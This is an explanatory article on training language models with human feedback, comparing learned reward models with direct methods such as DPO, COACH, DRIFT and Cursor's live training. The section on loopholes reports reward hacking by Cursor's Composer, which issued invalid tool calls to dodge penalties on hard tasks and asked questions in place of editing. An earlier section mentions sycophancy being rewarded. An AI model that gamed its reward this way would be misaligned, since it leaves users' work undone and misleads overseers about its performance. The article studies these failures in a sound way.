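# Training Language Models on Raw Human Feedback or on a Learned Reward Model: Bias, Drift and Responsiveness to Users

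## How human feedback becomes a training signal

A large language model first learns by predicting the next piece of text across a vast collection of documents. After this stage, called pretraining, the model can continue almost any passage, but it has no particular tendency to answer a question and stop. The RLHF Book, an online textbook by the researcher Nathan Lambert, gives an example from Meta's Llama 3.1. Prompted with the start of a sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006, the pretrained version supplied the right name and then continued with unrelated dated entries. Further training turns such a model into an assistant, and part of that training uses people's judgments of its answers.

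The best-known way of using those judgments is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare the language model's answers, a second model (the reward model) learns to predict their judgments, and the language model then trains on the reward model's scores. Other methods train the language model directly on the judgments, without a reward model. Which approach works better depends on what the reward model gets wrong, who does the judging, and how quickly people's wishes and the language model's answers change.

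Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a system acts, receives a numerical reward and adjusts its behaviour to collect more. In its terminology, the language model being trained is the *policy*, written π(y | x), the probability that the model produces response y to prompt x. For each prompt, the probabilities of all possible responses sum to 1, so training that makes some responses more likely makes others less likely.

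### Preference pairs and binary reactions

Nobody has a formula for a good answer to a request for advice or a poem, but people can usually tell which of two attempts is better. Lambert points out in *Preference Data*, a chapter of the same textbook, that this is far easier than writing a good answer from scratch. The standard record of such a judgment is a preference pair: a prompt x, the winning response y_w, and the losing response y_l. Both responses may contain errors, since the pair records only that someone thought one was better than the other.

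The people who produce these pairs are mostly *annotators*, paid to judge responses under written guidelines. Developers often ask them for more than a choice between two responses. An early interface at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had an eight-point scale from a strong preference for one response to a strong preference for the other, though the developers reduced each answer to a win or loss before training on it. OpenAI's annotators ranked between four and nine responses at a time. A ranking of nine yields 36 pairs, though they overlap heavily.

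A binary reaction concerns a single response. A chatbot user presses thumbs-up or thumbs-down, or attaches an emoji, without seeing an alternative response. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) describe a system at Meta that uses such reactions. They list several possible signals, including whether the person continues the conversation, the mood of the next message, and whether the person returns the following day. For training, they chose the heart emoji, which they call a Love Reaction. A response that received one is labeled 1, and every other response is labeled 0. The zeros therefore include answers that people disliked, answers they found adequate, and answers they liked but didn't mark with a heart.

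### The standard sequence

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the three-step recipe that most later work follows. OpenAI used it to train InstructGPT and later reused the methods for ChatGPT.

1. *Supervised fine-tuning.* Annotators write good answers to a set of prompts, and the pretrained model learns to imitate them. OpenAI used about 13,000 prompts here.
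2. *Reward modelling.* The fine-tuned model produces several responses to each prompt, annotators rank them, and a separate *reward model* learns to give higher scores to the responses that people preferred. This step used about 33,000 prompts.
3. *Reinforcement learning.* The policy answers a further 31,000 or so prompts, the reward model scores each answer, and an algorithm named proximal policy optimisation (PPO) adjusts the policy so that high-scoring answers become more likely.

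The third step uses no human labels. Human feedback reaches the policy through the reward model's scores, including scores for responses unlike any that an annotator read.

*Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) defines RLHF as any method that combines feedback collection, reward modelling and policy optimisation. This definition excludes methods with no reward model, although many writers group them with RLHF as preference training. Preference training is now one of several components of language model training. The RLHF Book places it between instruction training and a newer kind of reinforcement learning that rewards answers a program can check, such as solutions to mathematics problems.

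### From comparisons to scores

A reward model has to turn a pile of wins and losses into a score for each response. The usual bridge is the *Bradley–Terry model*, a statistical assumption from 1952 about paired comparisons. It supposes that every response has a score r(x, y), and that the chance of a person preferring one response to another depends only on the difference between the two scores:

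$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma(\Delta) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\Delta}}, \qquad \Delta = r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)$$

The symbol ≻ means "preferred to", Δ is the difference between the two scores, and σ is the logistic function, which converts any number into a probability. If two answers score 1.2 and 0.7, the difference is 0.5 and σ(0.5) = 1/(1 + e^−0.5) ≈ 0.62, so the model predicts that people will choose the higher-scoring answer about 62% of the time. Equal scores give 50%, a difference of 1 gives 73%, and a difference of 2 gives 88%. Scores of 101.2 and 100.7 would also give 62%, because adding the same amount to the score of every response to a prompt leaves the differences unchanged. A Bradley–Terry score is therefore meaningful only relative to the score of another response to the same prompt.

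To build the reward model, engineers usually take a language model, remove its last layer and put in one that outputs a single number. Training then adjusts its parameters, written φ, to make the following loss as small as possible:

$$\mathcal{L}(\phi) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)\big]$$

Here 𝔼 is an average over the dataset 𝒟 of preference pairs. If the reward model scores the winner 0.5 above the loser, the pair adds 0.47 to the sum before averaging; if it scores the winner 0.5 below, the pair adds 0.97. Training therefore raises winners' scores and lowers losers' scores, most strongly where the current order is wrong. Disagreement between annotators limits how far apart the scores move. If 62 annotators in 100 choose the first of two answers, the loss for that comparison is lowest at a gap of about 0.5, because a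 wider gap would raise the loss on the 38 dissenting votes by more than it reduced the loss on the other 62.

All this assumes that one hidden score lies behind the judgments. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) calls this score a latent reward. Scores are ordinary numbers, so if A scores higher than B and B scores higher than C, then A must score higher than C. Lambert notes in *Lecture 8* of a course that accompanies the textbook that real preferences over complicated things can be circular, and no set of scores can represent that.

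Binary reactions need a different loss, since there is no losing response to subtract. Han and colleagues train a classifier, P[Love], to estimate the probability p that a response will receive a heart. For a label s of 1 or 0, the loss on one example is

$$-\,s\log p - (1-s)\log(1-p)$$

which is the ordinary binary cross-entropy of statistics. P[Love] is a *user signal model*, meaning a reward model that predicts a user's reaction where InstructGPT's reward model predicts an annotator's choice.

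### Training the policy against the scores

Once a reward model exists, the obvious course is to train the policy for the highest possible score. Developers hold back from this, because the reward model has learned from a limited range of responses and its scores are unreliable far outside that range. They subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model. In the form that Rafailov and colleagues give, the policy trains to maximise

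$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D},\;y\sim\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\big]$$

The first term is the expected reward, which is the average score r_φ(x, y) over prompts x drawn from the dataset and responses y generated by the current policy π_θ (θ stands for its parameters). In the second term, π_ref is the reference policy, normally the model after supervised fine-tuning. D_KL is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. It equals the average of log(π_θ(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) over responses that the current policy generates. The *KL coefficient* β sets the weight of the penalty.

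Training subtracts the penalty from each response's score. If the policy now produces some response ten times as often as the starting model did, the logarithm of that ratio is about 2.3, so with β at 0.2 the response's score falls by 0.46. A smaller β penalises departures from the starting model less and makes the optimisation stronger. Some papers define β as the inverse, so their formulas need converting before they can be compared with this one. Rafailov and colleagues note that the penalty also preserves variety and stops the policy from collapsing onto a single high-scoring answer. Ouyang and colleagues included it to limit overoptimisation, which is raising a reward score past the point where the quality it stands for stops improving.

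This objective has an exact solution. For a given reward, the best possible policy is

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\;\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\Big)$$

The solution multiplies the starting model's probability of a response by exp(reward/β), then divides by Z(x), the sum of these products over all possible responses, so that the probabilities add up to 1. Dividing one response's probability by another's cancels Z(x), so the odds between any two responses equal their starting odds multiplied by exp(reward difference/β).

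The earlier 62% preference corresponds to a score difference of 0.5 between two answers. If these are the only possible answers to a prompt and are equally likely at the start, the optimal policy with β at 1 gives the preferred answer 62% of the time, matching the share of people who favoured it. With β at 0.5 the figure rises to 73%, and with β at 0.1 it reaches 99.3%. A small enough β therefore turns a modest majority among the judges into near-uniform behaviour in the model.

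The result also depends on the starting model. If the preferred answer starts with a probability of 1% and the other answer with 99%, a β of 0.5 raises the preferred answer to under 3%, while a β of 0.1 raises it to about 60%. An answer that starts at zero stays at zero whatever its score.

A real training run only approaches this solution. Z(x) is a sum over every text the model could write, which nobody can compute, so PPO works from samples. Rafailov and colleagues rearranged the formula for the solution to obtain *direct preference optimisation* (DPO), which trains the policy on preference pairs without fitting a separate reward model.

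### Whose feedback, through what, and how often

Discussions of "learning from users" tend to run together three decisions that a developer can make separately.

Developers have to choose whose feedback to use. For InstructGPT, OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, screened them with a test, gave them detailed instructions and answered their questions in a shared chat room. The contractors judged responses to prompts that mostly came from OpenAI's customers, and Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that an annotator who reads only the prompt may misjudge what its author wanted. A user who reacts to a chatbot knows what they wanted, but works under no guidelines and may have no way of checking whether the answer is true. When many people each judge their own exchange, the result is *distributed feedback*. Some arrangements fall in between. For *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement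 Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022), Anthropic paid crowdworkers to hold their own conversations with a model and pick the better of two replies at each turn, and largely let them decide what "helpful" meant.

Another decision is whether to put a reward model between the feedback and the policy. Without one, the policy trains on *raw feedback*. The most direct example comes from robotics. *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues, 2017) presents COACH, an algorithm that trains a robot using positive or negative signals from a person watching it move. The algorithm computes the change to the policy's parameters that would make the recent action more likely, then multiplies that change by the person's signal, so praise makes the action more likely and criticism makes it less likely. Because people take a fraction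 of a second to react, the algorithm credits each signal to a slightly earlier action. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019) describes a later version that uses neural networks and restricts the signal to −1, 0 or 1.

Live feedback can also train a reward model. TAMER, the forerunner of COACH, collected the same kind of signal from a watching trainer but used it to fit a reward function, and chose actions by that function's estimates. Feedback from users can be handled the same way. Han and colleagues present their framework as aligning models "directly" to users' signals, which is a fair description of the signal's source, but the policy trains on P[Love]'s predictions of heart emojis rather than on the emojis themselves.

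The remaining decision is how often to collect new human judgments, which is easy to confuse with how often the model generates new responses. During the reinforcement-learning step of standard RLHF, the policy constantly generates responses and trains on them, so the responses are *on-policy*, meaning they come from the current version of the model. But the human judgments behind the scores are as old as the reward model's dataset. *Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model* (2024) uses "online" for a setting where the algorithm can collect new preferences during training. The algorithm collects them in large batches because updating a language model after every comparison would take too many resources.

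Developers differ in how often they collect new feedback and retrain their models. OpenAI could repeat the reward-modelling and reinforcement-learning steps for InstructGPT, but most of its comparisons came from the early, supervised versions of the model. Anthropic retrained its reward models and policies roughly every week and gave the new versions to its crowdworkers. Lambert describes a typical commercial contract as six weeks of weekly data deliveries, and the RLHF Book reports that leading models by 2026 go through many rounds of training. Some research on repeated rounds involves no people. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) replaces the human judges with a much larger reward model, so the true score can be measured, but the experiment doesn't account for people changing their minds.

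The four kinds of system below combine these decisions in different ways.

| System | Example | Who judges | What the policy trains on | Renewal of human judgments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Live human reward | MacGlashan and colleagues | A trainer watching the robot | The trainer's signals | Continuous |
| DPO on annotators' pairs | Rafailov and colleagues | Annotators | Preference pairs | Usually none: a fixed dataset |
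| Reward model of annotators | Ouyang and colleagues | About 40 contractors | Scores that predict annotators' choices | Possible in rounds |
| Reward model of user reactions | Han and colleagues | Users of Meta's chatbot | Scores that predict heart emojis, alongside other reward models | When developers collect new reactions and retrain |

A developer could also run DPO on new pairs every week, or train a policy on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings without a reward model. For the second option, Lambert points to Kahneman–Tversky optimisation (KTO), which accepts single positive or negative labels. A comparison between DPO on annotators' pairs and a reward model of user reactions changes both who judges the responses and how the model is trained, so either could explain a difference in the outcome.

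### Bias, drift and responsiveness

*Bias* here means a systematic tilt in the training signal that comes from the people who judge, or from how a developer selects, instructs and questions them. Careless mistakes largely cancel out over enough comparisons, but a preference that most annotators share, such as a liking for long answers, remains however many annotators a company hires. Selection can introduce bias before anyone judges a training pair. Casper and colleagues observe that OpenAI picked annotators partly for their agreement with its own researchers. User feedback is biased too, if only because people who press a feedback button may differ from those who never do. One recurring bias is *sycophancy*, which means agreeing with or flattering a user at the expense of accuracy or sound judgment. Both annotators and users may reward it.

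*Drift* is a growing mismatch between the training signal and what people now want from the model's current responses. It can arise because people change. *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (Lambert, Gilbert and Zick, 2023) points out that reinforcement learning developed around fixed rewards, whereas human preferences keep shifting with experience. Drift can also arise because the model changes, when training leads the policy to produce kinds of response that nobody had seen when the judgments were made. Engineers also use "drift" for a policy's movement away from its starting point, measured by the KL divergence. This is different, because a policy can move far from its start while staying close to what people want.

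*Responsiveness* is the degree to which a model's behaviour fits what its actual users need, including where users differ from one another, and changes when their needs change. A high rate of thumbs-up is weak evidence of responsiveness, because people also press the button for flattery and for confident mistakes they cannot spot. Training on feedback from users is not enough to make a model responsive. If developers pool a million reactions into one score and train every answer towards it, a user whose wishes differ from the majority's may get no more of what they asked for than from a model trained on the judgements of 40 contractors.

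## The case for training on people's feedback directly

A reward model estimates how people would judge a response. Wherever the estimate is wrong, a policy can earn a higher score by producing answers that people don't want, and stronger optimisation makes those errors matter more. Supporters of direct training conclude that a developer who already has people's judgments should train on them directly. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment*, a guide from an open-source software project, applies this argument to a code editor. The editor records whether a programmer accepted each suggestion. That record can serve as the reward, so nobody has to train a second model to predict the programmer's choice.

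An older argument for direct training comes from robotics. People's feedback on an action depends partly on how the learner has been behaving, and a reward model that gives each action one fixed score will not account for this.

### Feedback as a comment on current behaviour

MacGlashan and colleagues asked online workers to train a virtual dog to reach a yellow square quickly without crossing any green ones. After every step, the worker gave feedback on a slider from −50 (punishment) to 50 (praise and treats). The researchers had secretly programmed the dogs' routes. On the first two walks, some workers saw their dog cut through the green squares, others saw it take a safe but long detour, and the rest saw it take the best route. On the third walk, every dog took the detour.

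All the workers saw the same first step of that third walk, but they rated it differently. Those who had watched a bad dog gave it 9.8 on average, those who had already seen the detour gave it −18.3, and those who had seen the best route gave it −10.8. Workers praised or criticised the same mediocre step depending on whether it improved on what they had seen before.

Reinforcement learning already has a quantity that behaves roughly like this, the *advantage*:

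$$A^{\pi}(s,a) = Q^{\pi}(s,a) - V^{\pi}(s)$$

Q is the total future reward the learner can expect if it takes action a in situation s and then follows its policy π. V is the average of Q over the actions the policy might take in that situation. Suppose three actions are worth 0, 5 and 10. If the learner almost always takes the worst one, V is close to 0 and the middle action's advantage, Q − V, is about 5. Once the learner almost always takes the best one, V is close to 10 and the middle action's advantage is about −5. The best action's advantage shrinks from 10 towards 0 as the learner adopts it, much as a trainer stops praising a dog for something it now does every time.

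COACH, the algorithm that MacGlashan and colleagues built on this observation, starts from a standard result about how to change a policy's parameters θ so that the expected total reward J rises:

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\big[\,Q^{\pi}(s,a)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a\mid s)\,\big]$$

The gradient of log π_θ(a | s) is the direction in which to move the parameters to make action a more likely. Subtracting V(s) from Q leaves the average unchanged, because the probabilities of all actions always sum to 1 and the changes in them therefore sum to 0:

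$$\sum_a \pi_\theta(a\mid s)\,V^{\pi}(s)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a\mid s) = V^{\pi}(s)\,\nabla_\theta \sum_a \pi_\theta(a\mid s) = 0$$

So Q can give way to the advantage. Most algorithms of this family train a second network, the critic, to estimate the advantage. COACH uses the trainer's signal f instead, with a learning rate α that sets the size of the step:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha\, f\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a\mid s)$$

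In the words of *Towards Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Feedback* (2021), "the human replaces the critic".

TAMER, which Knox and Stone introduced in 2009, instead chooses actions using a learned prediction of the trainer's feedback. According to *Learning User Preferences via Reinforcement Learning with Spatial Interface Valuing* (2019), it does not separately calculate what an action will lead to, on the assumption that the trainer has already considered the long-term effects.

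MacGlashan and colleagues tested COACH and TAMER on a small wheeled robot, with one of the researchers as trainer. COACH learned all five behaviours, each in under two minutes. TAMER learned the three simple ones, such as following a ball, but failed at the two that the trainer built up from parts. TAMER also forgot behaviours it had learned, and the researchers could reproduce this. They gave the robot many rapid rewards for staying still near the ball, then trained it to move forward when it saw a cylinder. When it saw both objects, it correctly stayed still, but after they rewarded it once for this, it drove forward. The single small reward had lowered TAMER's estimate of the value of staying still, whereas under COACH any positive signal makes the action more likely.

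This comparison involved one trainer, who knew how COACH worked, and the researchers describe the robot's behavior without reporting success rates. The forgetting also comes from TAMER's type of predictor, which treats each signal as an absolute value. A Bradley–Terry reward model learns from comparisons, and a person who has become harder to please may still choose the same answer from a pair. Thumbs-up ratings are more vulnerable because a user may stop rewarding a kind of answer that once impressed them.

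COACH also has a weakness, because its proof of convergence requires the trainer's feedback to match the advantage on average. A detour that a dog always takes has an advantage of zero, yet workers who had seen it before rated it −18.3. They seem to have compared the dog's route with the best one as well as with its past behaviour. In *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace*, Shah, Halpern and colleagues (2021) analysed COACH under three kinds of feedback and found that it can settle on inferior behaviour under each, including advantage feedback. They propose a modified version and prove that it converges for all three.

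### Direct preference optimisation, step by step

Developers of language models seldom have a trainer watching every response. They more often have a stored set of preference pairs, which DPO can use. The derivation by Rafailov and colleagues begins with the exact solution to the penalised objective, in which the best policy π* multiplies the starting model's probabilities by exp(r/β) and divides by Z(x). Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

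$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

This expresses the reward of a response in terms of how much more likely the best policy makes it. The Bradley–Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so the incomputable Z(x) cancels:

$$r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}$$

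The last step replaces the unknown π* with the policy in training, π_θ, and calls the right-hand side the margin m. The policy's parameters then take the place of the reward model's parameters in the loss for fitting preferences:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[\log \sigma(m)\big]$$

For a single pair, the gradient of this loss is

$$-\,\beta\,\sigma(-m)\,\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w\mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\big]$$

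Each training step moves against the gradient, making the winner more likely and the loser less likely. The factor σ(−m) makes the step large when the policy ranks the pair wrongly and small when it ranks the pair correctly by a wide margin.

Suppose a prompt has only three possible answers, A, B and C, and the starting model gives them with probabilities of 20%, 50% and 30%. An annotator prefers A to B, and β is 0.1. In this toy policy, each answer has one adjustable number, and its probability is proportional to the exponential of that number. At the start, the policy and the reference model are identical, so m is 0, the loss is 0.69, and βσ(−m) is 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05. The bracket is +1 for A's number, −1 for B's and 0 for C's. With a learning rate of 10, chosen to make the effect visible, one step adds 0.5 to A's number and subtracts 0.5 from B's. The probabilities become about 35%, 33% and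 32%. The margin is now 0.1 and the loss is 0.64, so the next step on this pair will be slightly smaller.

C rose from 30% to 32% even though nobody judged it, because B lost more probability than A gained. In a real language model, the answers also share parameters, so a training step on one pair changes the probability of very many other answers.

DPO removes the separate reward network and the stage in which the policy generates answers and trains on their scores. The policy still defines a reward implicitly, as β log(π_θ/π_ref) plus a constant that depends only on the prompt, so the DPO paper's subtitle, *Your Language Model is Secretly a Reward Model*, is mathematically exact. After the step above, this implicit reward gives a probability of σ(0.1), or 52.5%, that a person will prefer A to B.

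DPO also keeps the Bradley–Terry assumption, so its implicit reward can't represent circular preferences any better than an explicit one can. With a small β, DPO can amplify a modest majority just as the standard method does. It removes the errors that come from fitting a separate model and then searching for its highest scores, but it keeps the errors in people's judgments and still has to generalise to answers that nobody compared. Experiments are needed to show whether the policy generalises better from the same pairs than a separate model would.

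### Turning complaints into preference pairs

Annotators charge for preference pairs, and chatbot users rarely supply them, but users do complain. *DRIFT* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) presents one of several methods that extract a training signal from ordinary conversations. The name stands for Dissatisfaction-Refined Iterative Preference Training and does not refer to a signal going out of date. The paper cites an estimate that only 1–3% of users give explicit feedback. In WildFeedback, a dataset of 88,920 conversations with ChatGPT, about 12% of conversations contain signs of dissatisfaction, such as a correction, and 5% contain signs of satisfaction.

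The method uses the reply that drew the complaint as the losing response. The current policy writes the winning response after reading the whole conversation, including the complaint and an instruction to do better. DPO trains the policy on these pairs, and in the next round the updated policy writes new winning responses to pair with the same losing ones. Before the first round, the policy trains on 491 conversations in which ChatGPT turned a dissatisfied user into a satisfied one.

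The loser should be a real failure because the bracket in the DPO gradient is a difference between two terms, one for each response. If the policy writes both responses, they grow more alike as it improves, the two terms nearly cancel, and little training signal remains. Using a reply that someone complained about as the loser keeps the two responses different. Wang and colleagues tested this by comparing their method with two others. SPIN uses replies that satisfied users as winners and the policy's own replies as losers. Iterative DPO uses two of the policy's own replies, one written with knowledge of the complaint and one without. The table gives scores on WildBench, a set of difficult requests from real users, after two rounds of training on about 4,000 examples.

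| Method | Winning response | Losing response | 7-billion-parameter model | 14-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | – | 48.7 | 55.1 |
| SPIN | Reply that satisfied a user | Policy's own reply | 37.9 | 44.0 |
| Iterative DPO | Policy's reply, knowing the complaint | Policy's reply, not knowing it | 48.9 | 56.6 |
| DRIFT | Policy's reply, knowing the complaint | Reply that drew the complaint | 51.1 | 57.6 |

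When trained with DRIFT on all of the roughly 11,000 dissatisfied examples, the smaller model scored 51.7 and the larger 58.3. Over five rounds of training the smaller model, the rival methods did best after the first round and then declined, while DRIFT improved until the fourth. The results are less clear on AlpacaEval 2, which measures how often a judge prefers a model's answers to a reference model's. The smaller model's win rate rose by 9 percentage points, but by only 3 after correcting for the judge's preference for long answers. On the corrected measure, iterative DPO beat DRIFT by 47.3% to 43.5% for the larger model after two rounds in the 4,000-example setting.

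DRIFT has no reward model, but other models still affect how users' feedback reaches the policy. GPT-4 identified the messages that expressed dissatisfaction, using criteria it had derived from conversations with thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The users were complaining about ChatGPT, while the policies were versions of Qwen2.5, an open model from Alibaba. No person checked that the new reply was better than the old one, although Wang and colleagues' theoretical guarantee assumes that it often is. Language models also score the replies on both benchmarks.

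It isn't clear how much the complaints contributed. Wang and colleagues ran the same recipe on UltraFeedback, a dataset in which GPT-4, rather than users, scored the responses, and the larger model reached 59.3 on WildBench, its best result in the main experiments. The gains seem to come largely from contrasting the policy's latest attempt with a poor answer, and users' complaints are one easy way to find poor answers.

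### Live training in a code editor

Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, trains on users' live reactions to its current model. Its Tab feature predicts a programmer's next edit and shows it as a suggestion, which the programmer accepts by pressing the Tab key. Jain (2025) explains in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* that Tab handles over 400 million requests a day, so Cursor has a very large record of what people accept and reject.

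The reward comes from a rule. In the simplified version that Jain gives, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If a suggestion has probability p of acceptance, its expected reward is

$$0.75p - 0.25(1-p) = p - 0.25$$

The expected reward is positive only when the chance of acceptance, p, is above 25%, so the best policy shows a suggestion above that threshold and otherwise shows nothing. The rule in production is more complicated and accounts for the suggestion's size. The update has the same form as COACH's, with this reward in place of the trainer's signal.

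Cursor trains Tab without a learned scorer. Jain contrasts this with GitHub Copilot, a rival product, which in 2022 used a small separate model to filter its suggestions. That model scored each suggestion using 11 features, such as the programming language and whether the programmer had accepted the previous suggestion, and Copilot withheld those that scored below 15%. Cursor's engineers preferred to change what Tab suggests. Jain supposes that Tab ends up with some internal estimate of the chance of acceptance, but nobody trains that estimate separately or optimises against it.

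The update is correct on average only for suggestions from the current version of the policy. After each step, Cursor therefore has to release the new version to users and watch how they respond, which takes 1.5 to 2 hours. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and its acceptance rate was 28% higher. If the volume of requests stayed the same, programmers accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01). The benefit was fewer unwanted interruptions. Jain doesn't report whether the accepted code was any better.

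Cursor has since applied a similar approach to Composer, its model for carrying out whole programming tasks. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes a cycle that took about five hours in March 2026. Cursor collects billions of tokens (fragments of text) from people's sessions with the current version, converts their reactions into rewards, updates the model, tests it for regressions and releases it. In a controlled comparison on users, Composer's edits were 2.28% more likely to stay in the code, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%. These changes are small but not trivial for this product, since a new code-search tool tested in the same way raised the share of code that people kept by only 0.3%.

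It is uncertain whether Composer's training is direct in the same sense as Tab's, and it may well involve a learned scorer. Jackson and colleagues don't explain how they turn a programmer's written reply into a numerical reward. In *Continually improving our agent harness*, Heule and Katz describe a language model that reads programmers' replies and judges whether the programmers were satisfied, but as a way of comparing versions of the product, not as a source of training rewards. ZenML's *Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation and Agent-Based Development Tools* (2025), a second-hand summary of a discussion among Cursor's staff, reports enthusiasm for reward models that the company could retrain frequently on user behaviour.

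User reactions are also only one part of Composer's training. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes large-scale reinforcement learning on simulated programming tasks, with rewards for correct code and additional rewards for style and communication. Jackson and colleagues present live training as a way to make up for what simulation leaves out, mainly the person giving the instructions.

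### Loopholes without a reward model

Cursor's training of Composer shows that a policy can exploit a reward that comes from real users. Composer reads files and runs commands by issuing tool calls in a set format. Cursor's engineers originally discarded examples with invalid calls, so these calls brought no negative reward, while failed attempts at hard tasks did. Composer therefore learned to issue invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail. The engineers fixed this by counting invalid calls as failures.

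The other case was harder to spot. Part of the reward depended on Composer's edits, so a risky edit could lower the reward but a clarifying question could not. Composer began to ask questions when it should have edited. Asking is often right, so the behaviour looked reasonable in any single conversation, but the overall rate of editing was falling steeply. The engineers noticed this through monitoring and changed the reward.

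In both cases, Composer could avoid a penalty by not really attempting the task. Tab's reward is also zero for showing nothing, but Cursor wants Tab to show nothing when the user is unlikely to accept a suggestion. Like a reward model, a hand-written rule for turning behaviour into reward is a proxy for what people want, and strong optimisation will exploit its flaws.

Jackson and colleagues accept that live training gives a policy more to exploit. They argue that it also makes cheating harder to sustain, because real users want their work done and will react badly, whereas in a simulation a cheating model simply gets a higher score. They add that if the reward captures what users want, raising it must improve the model. That condition failed in both loopholes, and the engineers' monitoring exposed at least the second. Still, a rule is easier to inspect than a neural network, and Cursor could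 repair this one and release a corrected model within hours.

### Where direct training works best

Direct training needs a lot of feedback, because reactions are noisy and each one applies only to the output that prompted it. Estimating an acceptance rate near 30% to within one percentage point takes about 8,000 suggestions. Tab receives that many requests in about two seconds, although not all lead to a suggestion. If users rate 2% of a chatbot's replies, the same precision takes 400,000 replies, and more if the developer wants separate estimates for different kinds of question. Jackson and colleagues describe Composer's signal as noisy even at Cursor's scale, and say it takes large batches to make progress.

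The feedback must also arrive before the policy has changed much. Tab's users respond to a suggestion almost at once, and Composer's usually respond within an hour. Jackson and colleagues expect this delay to grow as people leave Composer to work alone for hours. They think the feedback will then be rarer but clearer, since people will be judging a finished result.

Training on feedback directly also requires knowing which output a reaction refers to. This is clear when a user presses Tab to accept a suggestion. With a robot that acts 30 times a second, one button press could refer to any of several recent actions. COACH handles this by keeping a record of recent actions, in which older ones count for less, and spreading the credit among them. A complaint at the end of a long programming session could refer to any of dozens of edits.

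Feedback can only reflect what the person knows when they give it, even if it is plentiful, prompt and specific. A programmer can often see within seconds that a suggested line is wrong. Someone who asks a chatbot how to fill in a tax form may press thumbs-up and learn months later that the answer was mistaken.

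## The case for putting a learned reward model in between

Cursor can train Tab on live reactions because programmers respond to its suggestions all day. In most reinforcement learning, however, the policy improves by producing a huge number of attempts, and people have time to judge only a few. Supporters of reward models would use those few judgments to train a model to predict human judgment, then use it to score the rest.

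*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) makes the general argument for splitting training into learning what to achieve, from people's feedback, and learning how to achieve it, through reinforcement learning. People then don't have to comment on every action, as they would if the policy trained directly on their feedback, or work out which action led to a good result. A COACH trainer has to signal whether each action was better than usual, which takes some idea of how to do the task, while someone training a reward model only has to recognise a good outcome. Developers can also check the reward model separately from the policy and reuse it to train a more capable policy.

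The argument depends on two assumptions that Leike and colleagues state openly: a model can learn people's intentions accurately enough, and, for many tasks, judging an outcome is easier than producing the right behaviour.

### A predictor trained alongside the policy

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, had already tried a learned reward model on simulated robots and Atari video games. They called using human feedback directly as a reward "prohibitively expensive" for systems that need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience. Their examples of the direct approach included COACH, which learns only while a trainer is giving feedback.

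Their system ran three processes at the same time:

1. The policy played the game or moved the robot, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusted it to collect more predicted reward.
2. The system took pairs of clips, each one to two seconds long, from the policy's behaviour. A person picked the better clip, called a tie or said that they couldn't tell.
3. A reward predictor trained on these comparisons with the Bradley–Terry model, taking a clip's score to be the sum of the predicted rewards for its steps.

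The predictor therefore kept being trained on judgments of the policy's current behavior. For the Atari games, it was trained on only the latest 3,000 comparisons so that new ones carried enough weight.

An Atari policy trained for 50 million steps, or about 930 hours of play. People compared 5,500 pairs of 25-step clips, so they saw at most 275,000 steps, or about 0.55% of the total. Christiano and colleagues put the share at less than 1% in the paper and at about 0.1% in the abstract of the conference version. Each comparison took three to five seconds. At the US minimum wage, about 5,000 comparisons would have cost $36, compared with $25 for the computing.

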